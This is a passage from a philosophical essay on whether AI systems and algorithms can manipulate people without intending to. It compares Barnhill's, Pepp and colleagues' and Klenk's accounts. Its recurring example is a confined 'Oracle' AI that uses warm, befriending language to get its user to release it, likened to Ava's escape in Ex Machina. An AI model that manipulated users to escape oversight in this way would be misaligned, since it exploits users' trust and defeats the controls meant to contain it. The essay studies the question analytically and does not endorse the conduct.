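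Other philosophers disagree with Wood's verdict on advertising. Robert Arrington argued that advertising very seldom manipulates its audience, and Michael Phillips collected a large body of empirical evidence that critics greatly overestimate its power over consumers. These disagreements are mostly about what advertising does to people, so Wood could be wrong about advertising and still be right that the advertiser's intentions don't settle whether it is manipulative.

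Some philosophers make a similar claim about online platforms and mean it literally, though calling the market a manipulator may sound like a figure of speech. Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt discuss systems that maximize engagement in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), the volume in which "Manipulative machines" appeared. The chapter treats manipulation by these systems as an emergent phenomenon, rather like collective action, that nobody can trace to any individual's intentions.

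### The Oracle and Facebook's advertising algorithm

The befriending case fits Barnhill's definition well. The Oracle's warm language acts directly on the user's emotions. Fondness is a poor reason to free a dangerous machine, just as the smell of baking is a poor reason to buy a house. Freeing it is also likely to be against the user's interest, since the user lives in the same world as the machine. Responding warmly to a friendly correspondent is normally a good trait, so Barnhill would probably call it a contextual weakness here. The case fits Wood's account too, because the user ought to be thinking about whether release is safe, and the attachment bypasses that thinking.

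Suppose instead that the Oracle is cold and businesslike, and truthfully tells the user that whoever frees it will become very rich while other people bear the danger. The user is greedy and frees it. This is much like Rove's advice to Bush, so on Barnhill's definition the Oracle has persuaded the user, not manipulated them. That may be correct, since "bribery" seems a better word. But the definition takes only the target's own interests into account, and most of the people an escaped Oracle could harm never spoke to it.

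Facebook's advertising algorithm predicts which advertisements each user will respond to and shows them those. Under Barnhill's definition, some of these advertisements count as manipulation and others don't. An advertisement for pizza that reaches a hungry person at dinner time is like the cookies in the bakery window. An advertisement for diet pills that reaches someone who has spent the evening looking at pictures that make her ashamed of her body is more like the cookies in the house, because shame is a poor guide to what to buy. A system that only predicts responses doesn't need to distinguish these cases. Wood's verdict is broader, since he already counts advertising as a manipulator and the algorithm is a very efficient way to advertise.

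Neither account requires anyone at Facebook to have wanted ashamed people to buy diet pills. The main attraction of influence-centred accounts is that people who complain that the algorithm manipulates them could be literally right.

### The mud and the stranger

An account of manipulation that leaves out intentions in order to include machines must leave them out in every other case too. Pepp and colleagues use two counterexamples to show why this is a problem.

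Mud doesn't manipulate people, yet it appears able to meet every clause of Barnhill's definition. Suppose Jane sees a streak of mud on the pavement and takes it for a crack. Her belief is false, so it falls short of the ideal for beliefs, and false beliefs about the ground ahead are typically not in a walker's interest. The mud's influence also seems direct enough, since it produced the belief simply by how it looks.

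The other counterexample is Daniel, the newly sober man who sees a stranger resembling his former partner and wants to drink. The stranger's face directly causes a desire that bypasses Daniel's judgement and is strongly against his interests. Barnhill's definition and Wood's account both seem to imply that the stranger manipulates Daniel. Pepp and colleagues explain in their Cardiff University article that cases like this are why relatively few philosophers have pursued accounts of manipulation that don't require intention.

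A stricter reading of "directly" would not help. Barnhill wants to count baking cookies to help sell a house as manipulation, and if a smell can influence buyers directly, a face can influence Daniel directly. Changing the seller's motive also turns her example into another counterexample. Suppose the seller baked the cookies because the children were hungry, and forgot that buyers were coming. The smell moves the buyers just as much and for equally bad reasons, but the seller hasn't manipulated them.

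AI researchers have met a similar problem. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) proposed a definition of manipulative communication for AI systems that produce language, and it did not require the system to intend to manipulate. The paper concedes that the definition may be too broad because it includes harmless cases, such as pictures of the dangers of smoking. Barnhill's clause about self-interest can exclude the smoking pictures, but it can't exclude the mud.

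One possible reply is that these cases are manipulation, because the word can be used for any influence. According to the encyclopedia, the evolutionary psychologist David Buss and his colleagues use "manipulation" more or less as a synonym for "influence" when they study how people affect one another. But in that sense a pocket calculator manipulates anyone who relies on its answer, which is not what people are asking about the Oracle. Even if the word covers only bad influences, a coat on a chair manipulates anyone who mistakes it for a cat. If the word is this broad, it is hardly worth warning anyone that an Oracle might manipulate them.

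A better version of the reply is that perhaps Daniel is manipulated even though the stranger doesn't manipulate him. This is less absurd, because it doesn't accuse the stranger of anything. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), Klenk distinguishes manipulated from manipulative behaviour and argues that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the relevant way. His account doesn't obviously apply to Daniel, since no injustice seems to explain Daniel's craving. The reply also wouldn't solve the puzzle about the Oracle, which is whether the Oracle manipulates its user, not just whether the user ends up manipulated.

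### The explanatory condition

Pepp and colleagues agree that the mud and the stranger don't manipulate anyone. They keep the idea that manipulation is a certain kind of influence, and add a requirement about why the influence is there. For a behaviour to count as manipulation, they write in the Cardiff University article, its presence must be "partly explained by its tendency to have this kind of influence". Combined with an account such as Barnhill's, this means that a behaviour manipulates people only if:

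1. it tends to influence them in the way that the account describes, and
2. it occurs partly because it tends to influence them in that way.

The second requirement is the explanatory condition. It is necessary for manipulation but not sufficient, so it supplements Barnhill's clauses. It applies to features, such as a person's looks, as well as to behaviour. It doesn't mention intentions either. When someone acts in order to have a certain effect, that effect helps explain the action, but a training process can also make a behaviour's effects part of the reason it occurs.

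The condition requires that the behaviour or feature be there at least partly because of its effect on people's judgement. The mud is there because, say, somebody walked across the pavement in dirty boots. The streak would be there even if mud never looked like a crack to anyone, so the condition excludes it.

The stranger inherited their looks and came to the restaurant for dinner. Daniel's reaction explains neither fact, so the condition excludes the stranger too. The hired lookalike is sitting at the next table because of the effect their face is likely to have on Daniel, so the condition includes them. It therefore separates the two cases, as the intention view does, but without making intention part of the definition. It also separates the seller who bakes for the buyers from the one who bakes for the children.

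The Oracle meets the condition because its language is warm for the effect this has on the user, and it would write differently if warmth didn't move users. The program that is courteous simply because its makers like courtesy does not meet it, even if a lonely user grows fond of the program. Joan's presents meet the condition because she gives them partly for the guilt they produce, whether or not she realizes this. Advertising generally meets it too. Companies repeat the slogans that sell and drop the ones that don't, so a slogan that has lasted for years has probably done so because of its effect on people.

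The condition also explains why a warm tone from the Oracle can be objectionable even though every answer has some tone, and any tone will affect the reader somehow. Nudges, which are subtle influences meant to improve people's choices, are defended on the similar ground that some influence is unavoidable, and the encyclopedia replies with a story about a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, and Jones takes advantage of this to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. He isn't excused because some bumping was inevitable. The encyclopedia uses the story to make a point about deliberate influence, but it also illustrates the point about explanation, because this particular bump happened to make the rival late, although he would have been jostled anyway.

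Philosophers who study deception have reached a similar view. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, argue that deceptive states are ones that have the function of causing misinformation. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) applies the idea to people, and holds that human behaviour is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead. On a common view, the function of a thing is the effect that explains why it is there, as pumping blood explains why animals have hearts. So if the function of a behaviour was to mislead someone, it was no accident that they were misled, even if nobody intended it. The explanatory condition is therefore close to a familiar idea, and looks less like an ad hoc fix for two counterexamples.

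It still needs testing. Except where a name is attached, the difficulties that follow are fresh arguments and not objections from the literature.

### Clicks and harm

The hypothetical Instagram algorithm learned from viewing times and clicks. It may therefore seem that the algorithm shows extremist propaganda because people click on it, and that the harm to their judgement is a side effect.

Many harmless things also win clicks. An algorithm may recommend a clear video about mending a tap because it keeps people watching. If it were enough for a behaviour to occur because it wins clicks, the condition would not distinguish the tap video from the propaganda. But if the behaviour has to occur because it harms judgement, the Instagram algorithm might not count as manipulating anyone, even though it was supposed to be a clear case of manipulation.

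Pepp and colleagues' own description suggests a solution. They say in the Cardiff University article that the algorithm shows the propaganda partly because this gets people to watch more of it than they would rationally have chosen to. The propaganda therefore gets clicks by harming people's judgement. If the videos stopped doing that, the clicks would stop and the algorithm would show something else. The tap video, by contrast, gets clicks because people want to mend a tap. So for the behaviour to be manipulation, the harm to judgement must help it succeed, but nobody has to measure or reward that harm.

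On this reading, the condition still excludes real side effects. Suppose a news site's software selects short headlines because they fit on a phone, and short headlines also happen to mislead readers. The site may be careless, but the headlines aren't manipulative, because their misleading effect doesn't explain why the software selects them. If the software instead selects short headlines because misled readers click on them, the headlines meet the condition.

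It can be hard to tell which explanation is correct, and *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) discusses the same problem for deception by language models. A model may favour a false statement for reasons unrelated to misleading anyone, and Shkolnikov uses the term "utility misattribution" for wrongly assuming that the model favours it because it misleads. The paper's example is a model playing a stock trader who may have used inside information. Denying the trade protects the gains if the model made it, but confessing to a trade it didn't make brings no such advantage. A model that favours the false denial but not the false confession is probably responding to the advantage of misleading someone.

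One could test the Oracle in a similar way, by comparing how it writes to users who can release it and to users who can't. If it is warm only to those who can, the prospect of release probably helps to explain the warmth. Equal warmth to everyone is less conclusive, because training might have kept the warm phrases for their effect on people who could release it, and the Oracle might then use them with everybody.

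The word "partly" is also a problem, because most popular things owe some of their success to people's weaker moments. Even an excellent novel sells a few copies because of a flattering quotation on the cover. If one click in a thousand comes from compulsion, compulsion is part of the explanation, and the condition doesn't specify how large a part it must be. Pepp and colleagues could allow manipulation to come in degrees, as Cohen does, but then it would be unclear whether some cases count as manipulation.

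### Advisers who want people to listen

A doctor tells her patients to stop smoking because some of them will. If nobody ever listened, she would probably stop telling them. She gives this advice partly because of its influence on people, and the same is true of most things people say to each other. Every adviser might therefore seem to meet the explanatory condition, leaving only Barnhill's other clauses to distinguish manipulation from ordinary advice.

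This isn't quite right, because the condition is about a particular kind of influence. A patient who gives up smoking because it causes cancer has not fallen short of any ideal. The doctor's advice works by giving people a good reason, so a tendency to harm their judgement can't explain why it works. The condition also excludes the mud and the stranger, which Barnhill's clauses can't do.

But the objection is right that the explanatory condition doesn't help separate good influence from bad. Suppose the doctor notices that patients listen more when she smiles, and starts smiling more. She now smiles because of the effect on their feelings. Whether this manipulates them depends entirely on whether trusting a doctor more because she smiles falls short of an ideal, in a way that is typically bad for patients. Reasonable people could disagree about that, and the explanatory condition can't settle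 it.

Barnhill's examples show how hard such disagreements can be to settle. She thought that some of Barack Obama's campaign speeches were manipulative because they inspired more hope than their content justified. Most of her friends thought the hope was justified. Others agreed with her that it wasn't, but saw nothing wrong with a bit of unjustified hope.

Noggle could settle such cases by asking how much hope the speaker believed was appropriate. An account designed for machines that may have no beliefs needs a standard that doesn't depend on the influencer, such as Christian Tarsney's comparison with what people would think if they had all the relevant public information and enough time. Without such a standard, it is unclear which tendency of the Oracle's behaviour to look for, so we can't ask whether that tendency explains the behaviour.

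### Wasp stripes and whining dogs

A hoverfly is harmless, but it has stripes like a wasp's because they tend to make other animals think it can sting. Suppose a hoverfly lands near a picnicker, who jumps up in fright and spills her tea. The stripes have given her a false belief and a needless fear, neither of which does her any good. The hoverfly seems to have manipulated her.

Some philosophers would not be troubled by the parallel result for deception. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* argues from the observation that animals and plants deceive although most of them can't form intentions. *Deception as Mimicry* goes further and treats deception as a kind of mimicry, partly to defend the functional approach. Biologists also speak of parasites manipulating their hosts. Someone used to talking this way may be happy to say that the hoverfly manipulates the picnicker, but most people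 would probably find that odd.

Barnhill's definition excludes a lot of mimicry because the target must have beliefs, desires or emotions that can fall short of an ideal. An orchid that attracts wasps by resembling a female wasp probably isn't manipulating them in this sense. But the picnicker certainly has beliefs, so the definition doesn't exclude that case. A defender could reply that the stripes evolved because of their effect on birds, and that a behaviour manipulates only the sort of target whose reactions explain it. This would be a bad rule for machines. Under it, if engineers trained an Oracle on one group of users and then gave it to a very different group, its warm language could not manipulate the new users, however well it worked on them. It seems better to accept the odd result about the hoverfly.

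Other animals fall between the hoverfly and a human manipulator. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) uses several levels of animal deception distinguished by Mitchell and Thompson (1986). An opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog whines at the door and its owner thinks it needs the toilet, but the dog may only have learned that whining gets it into the garden. A poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes, and would play differently against someone who would react differently.

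The explanatory condition applies equally to the dog and the poker player, since both behave as they do because of what their behavior gets other people to do. An Oracle that uses warm phrases only because training kept them is more like the dog. Plenty of owners would say their dog manipulates them, which is some support for Pepp and colleagues, but not strong support. The dog does want to go out, and the owners may be thinking of that desire when they call it manipulation.

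The newborn baby whose cry brings the midwife is a harder case. Pepp and colleagues can deny that the cry is manipulation as long as it usually gives her a good reason to come. But suppose newborns often cried when nothing was wrong, and had evolved to do so because tired adults can't ignore the sound. The cry would then seem to meet both requirements. Anyone who still thinks the baby isn't manipulating the midwife has a reason to doubt that the explanatory condition can replace intention.

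### Answers that nobody has given before

Training can keep a phrase because it worked, but only after someone has tried it. A capable Oracle will often write things that nobody has written before, and it is not obvious how a completely new answer could occur because of the effects that answer tends to have.

Often only the wording of an answer is new. If training made the Oracle warm because warmth wins people over, then a new warm sentence is another example of that habit, and the habit's past success explains it. But any answer is an example of many habits. The same sentence may also be in plain English, which training may have kept because it helps people understand. The test is whether the answer is an example of a habit that harms people's judgement and that training kept for that reason.

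An answer can also be new by pure chance. Shkolnikov imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit this to the user. A quarter of the time it trades and does not admit it, which looks like deceit, but nothing has selected that combination for its effect on the user. Similarly, an Oracle might produce a charming sentence at random, and the user might release the Oracle as a result. The explanatory condition implies that this isn't manipulation, which seems right. It is much like Daniel's bad luck in seeing that particular stranger.

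The most worrying Oracle would predict how a particular user would react to various answers and give the one most likely to get the Oracle released, rather than relying on habit or chance. The condition can cover this case if the predicted effect counts as explaining why the Oracle gave that answer. But an Oracle that chooses its words by predicting what they will make someone do already has something very like an intention.

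*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) uses "intent" in about this way. On its definition, a system has intent if observers can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. The paper suggests looking at whether a system adapts its behaviour to maintain or increase its influence on a person. If that is enough for an intention, the predicting Oracle manipulates its user on the intention view too. The two views would then differ mainly on simpler machines, which repeat whatever has worked before without predicting anything about their readers.

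## The view that manipulation is indifference to people's reasons

Michael Klenk focuses on why the influencer used one method rather than another. On his account, a manipulator wants some effect and uses whatever will produce it, without caring whether the method shows the target any reason to go along. The intention view focuses instead on what the influencer is trying to do, and influence-centred accounts focus mainly on what happens to the target.

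### What the manipulator doesn't care about

The fullest definition comes from Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*. A person acts manipulatively if and only if:

1. they aim to get someone to do, think or feel something by some method, and
2. they disregard whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A method reveals reasons, in Klenk's sense, if it makes the target more likely to do what her reasons support, and to do it because she recognises those reasons. The method doesn't have to be an argument, since a frightened shout can reveal a reason to get out of the road.

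On this account, a manipulator can care about people's welfare while being indifferent to whether his method shows them reasons. The cafeteria manager may care a great deal about the students' health, but he still manipulates them if he would arrange the food the same way whether or not this showed them any reason to eat salad. A marketer whose poster sets out the real benefits of a new drug can avoid manipulating passers-by without caring about their goals at all.

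Klenk compares manipulation with bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar wants people to believe something false, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether it is true or false. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk 2024) points out that most fraudsters don't deceive for the sake of deceiving. Someone who sends a parent a fake message from a child in distress wants the money, and would presumably tell the truth if that paid just as much. Klenk used to call this attitude carelessness, but changed the word to "indifference" because many manipulators plan very carefully. Iago, for example, plans his manipulation of Othello in detail, but is indifferent to whether Othello sees what he really has reason to do.

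### Manipulation in plain sight

The account handles open manipulation better than the hidden-influence account does. In one of Barnhill's examples, Janice has booked a trip to New York City, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be "sick with fear", until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Mike hides nothing, so he doesn't manipulate her according to the hidden-influence account. He also doesn't manipulate her by Noggle's 1996 definition, because he thinks she ought to feel extremely guilty. He does manipulate her by Klenk's definition, provided that he would have said the same thing whether or not it showed her a reason to stay at home. That seems likely. Her parents' worry may well be a reason to cancel, but he kept mentioning it after she already knew about it.

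Klenk adds an example from online advertising. Zaire works in marketing and knows exactly how targeted advertisements work. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more of them for baby products. Despite her knowledge and her best efforts to ignore them, she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

Klenk rejects the view that manipulation must be hidden, because it implies that people who see through manipulation are no longer being manipulated. He argues that whether a car salesman is manipulating a buyer should depend on what the salesman does, not on whether the buyer notices. He also worries that the view would lead governments to teach the public to spot manipulation when they ought to restrain the people who practise it. On his account, a user who knew exactly why an Oracle was so friendly, and released it anyway, would still have been manipulated.

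The definition's drawback is its breadth. Klenk accepts that it may include coercion, and that it includes many ordinary sales, because sellers seldom aim to show buyers their reasons. He replies that manipulation isn't always wrong, and that parents of small children often manipulate them quite properly. This answers the complaint that the account condemns too many people, but not that it wrongly calls them manipulators. Even Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, says that dressing up for a job interview doesn't look like manipulation. Yet a candidate who would wear anything that got them the job seems to satisfy both parts of the definition.

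### Functions in place of aims

The definition still requires an aim, as Baron's does, so it doesn't yet cover a machine that has none. In the 2024 paper on generative AI, Klenk instead defines manipulation as influence that has an aim but whose method isn't chosen in order to reveal reasons. He adds that an aim can be a function, so animals, automated systems and even simple tools have aims in this sense. The function of YouTube's "watch next" feature, for instance, is to keep people watching, not to show them reasons to watch, so the feature counts as manipulative whatever its engineers intended.

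The change also covers manipulation that nobody planned. Some software tests several versions of a web page and automatically adopts the most successful one. That version may be a "roach motel", a design that makes a subscription tiresome to cancel. Its function is to lock customers in, even if the website's owner only asked for better sales and never looked at the page.

It matters which effect counts as the function. YouTube could say that its recommendations exist to help people find videos, and an Oracle's makers would say that its answers exist to inform. In *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), Klenk determines the function by what the system optimises for. This is the better choice for the Oracle, because training can give a phrase a function that the makers never wanted.

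Functions also help with a problem in Klenk's earlier work. In 2020 Klenk argued that the algorithms behind social media feeds manipulate people because they do not intend to reveal users' reasons to them. By that standard, almost any influence by a machine without intentions would count as manipulation. But a machine can have the function of revealing a reason without understanding what a reason is. A smoke alarm, for example, has the function of alerting people to a reason to leave the building.

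Klenk still concedes that generative AI might be manipulative by its very nature, which would blur the line between legitimate and illegitimate uses of it. That probably depends on its training. If engineers reward a chatbot only for pleasing its users, the purpose of its answers is not to reveal reasons, though it may be if they reward the chatbot for setting out the evidence.

### Where the explanatory condition gives a different answer

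Klenk regards Pepp and colleagues' approach as related to his own. Both exclude accidental influence without mentioning intentions. The mud has no function, and the stranger's face isn't there for Daniel's benefit or harm. Both also count the Instagram algorithm that shows people extremist propaganda as manipulative. But the explanatory condition requires a bad influence to be part of the explanation, while Klenk requires only that revealing reasons not be part of it.

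The two accounts differ over influences that are good for people but that the influencer uses only as a means. Under the explanatory condition, recommending the video about mending a tap is not manipulation, because no harm to viewers' judgement explains why the algorithm recommends it. On Klenk's account, the recommendation looks as manipulative as the propaganda. The algorithm would have shown anything else that held people's attention equally well, and Klenk doesn't think that revealing reasons to people rules out manipulation if the influencer does it only because it works. For the same reason, he counts the arguing case as manipulation.

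The tap video supports Pepp and colleagues, because someone who wanted to mend a tap and learned how has little to complain about. Klenk could reply that a source that would have given bad advice just as readily doesn't deserve trust. That is true, but a source can be untrustworthy without being manipulative.

The verdicts can also differ in the other direction. Suppose a charity keeps using a film partly because it shows donors what their money does, and partly because it leaves them too upset to compare charities. The charity would drop the film if it stopped informing people. On Klenk's view, the charity is not manipulating anyone, because revealing reasons plays "a decisive role" in its choice of method. The explanatory condition requires only that the harm to donors' judgement be part of why the charity uses the film, so on that view the film may well be manipulative.

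Both approaches depend on knowing why a machine behaves as it does. In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) objects to the explanatory condition on the grounds that nobody can explain many outputs of complex learning systems. Klenk's account has the same problem, though perhaps in a milder form. Klenk suggests comparing what the system did with what it would have done if the goal had been to reveal reasons to that user. A discrepancy is a sign of indifference, and it may be possible to find one without knowing the system's inner workings.

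### The verdict on the befriending case

*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* opens with an example from the film *Ex Machina* that resembles the befriending case. Ava, an android, pretends to love an engineer, Caleb, so that he will help her escape from her creator. He does, and she leaves him to die. The Oracle escapes in much the same way, though it can only use text.

On the function-based version of Klenk's account, the Oracle manipulates its user whether or not it has a plan. The function of its warm wording is to make the user attached to the Oracle and willing to release it. If the goal had been to reveal reasons for or against release, the Oracle would have written about what it might do once it was free. The program that is courteous only because its makers like courtesy does not manipulate its lonely user, since its courtesy doesn't have the function of affecting anyone's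 choices.

On this view, the Oracle has manipulated the user even if it is harmless and the user has every reason to set it free, because its warmth doesn't show the user any of those reasons.

### Stones and plastic seats

One objection is that a stone on a mountain path is also indifferent to people's reasons, yet it doesn't manipulate a walker who mistakes it for a sleeping dog and turns back. Klenk replies that the stone isn't there to affect walkers, so it doesn't meet the first part of the definition.

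This answer doesn't work for objects that people make to affect each other. Suppose a fast-food restaurant installs hard plastic seats so that customers will leave sooner. The seats' function is to influence people, and it doesn't include revealing reasons to them. One might say that the restaurant is manipulating its customers, but it would be very odd to say that the seats are. Yet the seats seem to meet the function-based definition as well as any algorithm does.

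Klenk treats indifference in people as a failing because he holds that manipulators violate a norm of care in dealing with others. But nothing can violate a norm that it could not follow. For example, a branch that blows through a red light does not break the rule that a driver would.

Klenk once called machines manipulative because they cannot care about reasons. In a note to *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, he was no longer sure, because this inability might instead mean that the concept of manipulation doesn't apply to machines. The inability could therefore imply either that every machine that influences people manipulates them or that none does.

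One possible reply is to deny that indifference has to be a failing. Klenk says that his concept of manipulation isn't a moral one, and the function-based version requires only that a certain explanation be absent. This reply is consistent, but it loses Klenk's account of why manipulation is wrong, when it is wrong. He traces the wrong to a lack of respect for people's ability to respond to reasons, and an absent explanation is not disrespectful. Without a claim about the influencer's attitude, the view also becomes hard to distinguish from an influence-centred account.

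It seems better to start from what the machine can do. A plastic seat affects people in only one way. A capable Oracle could write an honest summary of the risks of releasing it as easily as a charming note, but its training led it to write the note. Its indifference therefore lies in which of many possible answers it gives, as a person's often does.

An Oracle also has the job of informing people. If its answer persuades the user without informing them, it has failed at that job, much as a smoke alarm fails when it stays silent in a fire. Nobody blames the alarm, so by this comparison the Oracle's lack of concern is a defect rather than a moral fault. A defect may be all that a machine without a mind can have. But this argument works better for Oracles than for recommendation algorithms, whose owners may never have given them the job of informing anyone.

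### Careless designers

The people who build machines can follow norms, so perhaps the failing is their lack of care, which is the last option on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list. This option avoids having to explain how a machine could be careless, but it leaves open whether the manipulator is the machine or the designer.

Sometimes the manipulator is clearly a person. The website owner who lets software adopt whichever page sells best wants customers to buy and doesn't care how the page persuades them. On Klenk's original definition, that makes the owner a manipulator and the software only a tool. But the Oracle's makers never wanted the user to release the machine, so they don't meet the first part of the definition, however careless they were about how the machine would persuade people.

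Their carelessness is more like that of a housing company whose neglected building collapses on its tenants, which is Graff's comparison for social media companies. The company is in the wrong whatever it intended, but it hasn't attacked anybody. Graff argues that online influence is wrong when it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained, at least if nothing outweighs the objection. Graff stays neutral on whether to call this manipulation. That seems the right approach to the Oracle's makers too. They knew enough about the danger to confine the machine, so they can't easily say it was unforeseeable.

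If the makers are not the manipulators, this view implies that the machine is, and that someone else's negligence makes it one. But when a dog bites a visitor, whether its owner trained it properly matters a lot for who should pay the doctor, and not for whether the dog bit the visitor. The designers' lack of care likewise seems to affect who is responsible for what the Oracle did, not whether it was manipulation.

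### Being manipulated by nobody

Klenk's separate account of being manipulated, in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, counts behaviour as manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. The model case is Othello, whom Iago leads to believe that his wife is unfaithful. If a bad dream had made Othello suspect her, he would have been just as wrong, but nobody would call his jealousy manipulated. If she really had been unfaithful, his belief would have been true, but he could still have complained about how Iago led him to it. If Iago had turned out to be a robot, exactly the same things would have been wrong with Othello's state of mind.

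The words "in the right way" are there because not everything an injustice causes is manipulated. Klenk borrows an example from the philosopher David Enoch, in which kidnappers lock a woman in a cellar that contains almost nothing but a piano. She starts playing to pass the time and develops a passion for it. An injustice led to her passion, but it isn't manipulated, because it could have developed in similar circumstances without any injustice.

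Klenk argues that an injustice doesn't need a culprit. For example, if a society has no words for sexual harassment, the women who suffer it can't explain what is happening to them. This is unjust even if no particular person is keeping the words from them. He concludes that technology can be part of an injustice without having intentions. Caleb has a right not to be seduced in the way Ava seduces him, so his behaviour is manipulated even if Ava cannot act manipulatively.

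On this account, the Oracle's user is manipulated if some injustice explains the decision to release the Oracle. The injustice is harder to identify. In mild cases such as flirting, Klenk finds one in the influencer's manipulative behaviour, but the dispute here is about whether the Oracle can behave manipulatively. The makers' negligence is a better candidate. They let the user talk to a machine whose training had made it good at exploiting affection, and the user can fairly resent that. Their negligence would then help to explain why the user is manipulated, even though it doesn't make anyone a manipulator.

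The account is probably too broad. When someone hands over a wallet to a robber with a gun, an injustice directly explains the victim's behaviour, but this is coercion rather than manipulation. Klenk also accepts that underpasses manipulate citizens if they are built so low that they keep those citizens from a public beach. It seems more natural to say that the citizens can't get to the beach. The account may need to add that the injustice works by impairing the person's judgement, which would bring it closer to Barnhill's.

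If an account along these lines is correct, people can be manipulated without a manipulator. Klenk points out that "manipulation" can refer either to an activity or to its result. Similarly, mushrooms can poison people without being poisoners. Defenders of the intention requirement could therefore deny that the Oracle manipulates its user while agreeing that the user is manipulated. People who feel sure that the Oracle is a manipulator may be reacting to what has happened to the user.

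Klenk admits that this can leave a "responsibility gap", with a victim and nobody to blame. He replies that we can still ask about the people who invented and deployed the machine, and that it matters more who has a duty to prevent such cases. But if the Oracle's makers had taken every reasonable precaution and its warmth still won the user over, it would be hard to say what the injustice was, and without an injustice the user would not count as manipulated.

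## The view that calling the Oracle manipulative is loose talk

People who think that manipulation requires an intention, and who doubt that machines have intentions, still have to explain why it seems so natural to say that the Oracle manipulates its user. The simplest explanation is that this is loose talk, like saying that a gull stole your sandwich. Everyone understands that remark, even though theft requires dishonesty and gulls aren't dishonest.

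In their chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection, Pepp and colleagues describe several versions of this view, which they say might appeal to two groups. Some people are convinced that manipulation requires a human-like intention and that machines have none. Others don't much care what manipulation is and only want to know whether it helps to think of machines as manipulative.

### The people behind the machine

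Someone who says that an algorithm is manipulating its users may mean that its makers are, just as a tenant who complains about a threatening letter means that her landlord threatened her. That reading is often correct. If a fraudster sets up a chatbot to befriend lonely people and ask them for money, the fraudster manipulates them and the chatbot is only the means. Pepp and colleagues report that Marcia Baron similarly thinks it a stretch to say that the institution of advertising manipulates people, and would rather say that advertisers do.

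In Pepp and colleagues' Instagram example, the engineer had no idea that the algorithm would learn to show people extremist videos. If the engineer doesn't manipulate viewers, "the algorithm manipulates viewers" can't be short for "the engineer manipulates viewers."

Graff doubts that the company has the missing intention, because philosophers disagree about whether a company can have intentions beyond those of its members. One could credit a company with an intention whenever that best explains its decisions and public statements, but companies control their statements carefully, so the statements are poor evidence. Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen, for example, see a manipulative intention in Google's advice that app developers consider several ways of making money. Graff replies that the advice doesn't cover how anyone will influence users. Individual employees are no better candidates, because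 a company as a whole may be able to foresee a harm that no single employee could, and nobody intends what they can't foresee. The only remaining candidate is the algorithm, but this explanation was meant to avoid attributing intentions to algorithms.

The makers' knowledge can also change while the algorithm stays the same. Suppose that on Monday nobody at Instagram knows what the algorithm is recommending. On Tuesday a manager finds out, sees that revenue is up, and leaves it running. The manager now wants the clicks and doesn't care how the company gets them, which is roughly what Baron requires of a manipulator. So the company manipulates Tuesday's viewers but not Monday's, although both groups watch the same videos for the same reasons. A defender could accept this, since a shopkeeper who unknowingly hands over a forged banknote commits no fraud until he finds out and hands over another.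 That seems right about the manager, but it is harder to accept about the viewers, because both groups would describe what happened to them in the same way.

The explanation works worst for the Oracle, because its makers never wanted anyone to release it. The makers may still be responsible for the harm. In the Cardiff University article, Pepp and colleagues expect companies to take precautions before releasing algorithms like Instagram's, even though they consider the algorithm the manipulator. People on both sides of this dispute could support the same rules.

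### Picturing a mind in the machine

A different explanation is that people project a mind onto the machine. Pepp and colleagues compare this with saying that a thermometer "tells" us the temperature, or that a washing machine has decided to play pranks. Such talk can help us predict what a machine will do, because we can work out what a person would do in its place and expect the same of the machine.

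One might compare the Oracle to a prisoner who wants to get out and can only write letters. The prisoner would flatter the guards who have keys, put little effort into the others, and avoid mentioning what he plans to do outside. If training has kept whatever phrases lead to release, these are good predictions about the Oracle too. A user who makes them is probably safer than one who thinks of the Oracle as a harmless text generator, but it would be a mistake to look inside the machine for the prisoner's longing to be free.

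Pepp and colleagues suspect that this method suits some things better than others. Picturing a person could help with an algorithm, since it may reflect how its programmers thought through a problem, but picturing a tobacco company as a manipulative person might only cause confusion. Their point about algorithms applies better to programs written line by line than to systems whose behaviour comes from training. Picturing the Oracle as a prisoner can also mislead, because a prisoner might soften when the guards are kind to him and an Oracle might not.

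If projection were the whole explanation, people would stop calling a machine manipulative once they stopped picturing a mind in it. This happens with the washing machine, whose owner would readily deny that it had really planned anything. But many people who complain about recommendation algorithms know that these are procedures for increasing clicks, and they are complaining about the procedure. Projection probably explains some people's reaction to the Oracle but not others'.

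### A word for criticising machines

People who don't think the machine has a mind may have another reason for calling it manipulative. According to Pepp and colleagues, someone who says that YouTube's algorithm manipulates viewers may be treating it as something to criticize and regulate. The speaker doesn't believe the algorithm has goals, but talks as if it did to get people to think about the harm, who is responsible for it, and what to do about it.

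But people can criticise the makers of unsafe ladders without blaming the ladders. If the only aim were to start an inquiry, calling the Oracle "dangerous" would be enough. People presumably choose "manipulative" because the harm comes from influencing someone's judgement, and in that case the word also describes the machine.

Even speaking loosely, it would be odd to call the streak of mud that Jane takes for a crack manipulative. So anyone who defends calling the Oracle manipulative as loose talk has to explain why the word suits the Oracle but not the mud. The obvious answer is that the Oracle harms people's judgement and behaves as it does partly because of this effect. Those are nearly the conditions that Pepp and colleagues set for real manipulation. The two sides would then agree about which machines to call manipulative, and why, and disagree only about whether the description is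 literally true.

This remaining disagreement could matter in court. To fine a company because its software manipulates customers, a judge has to find that the software does manipulate them, under whatever definition the law adopts. It would be strange to impose the fine if calling the software manipulative were only a useful pretence.

### Nyholm on "manipulation-like" influence

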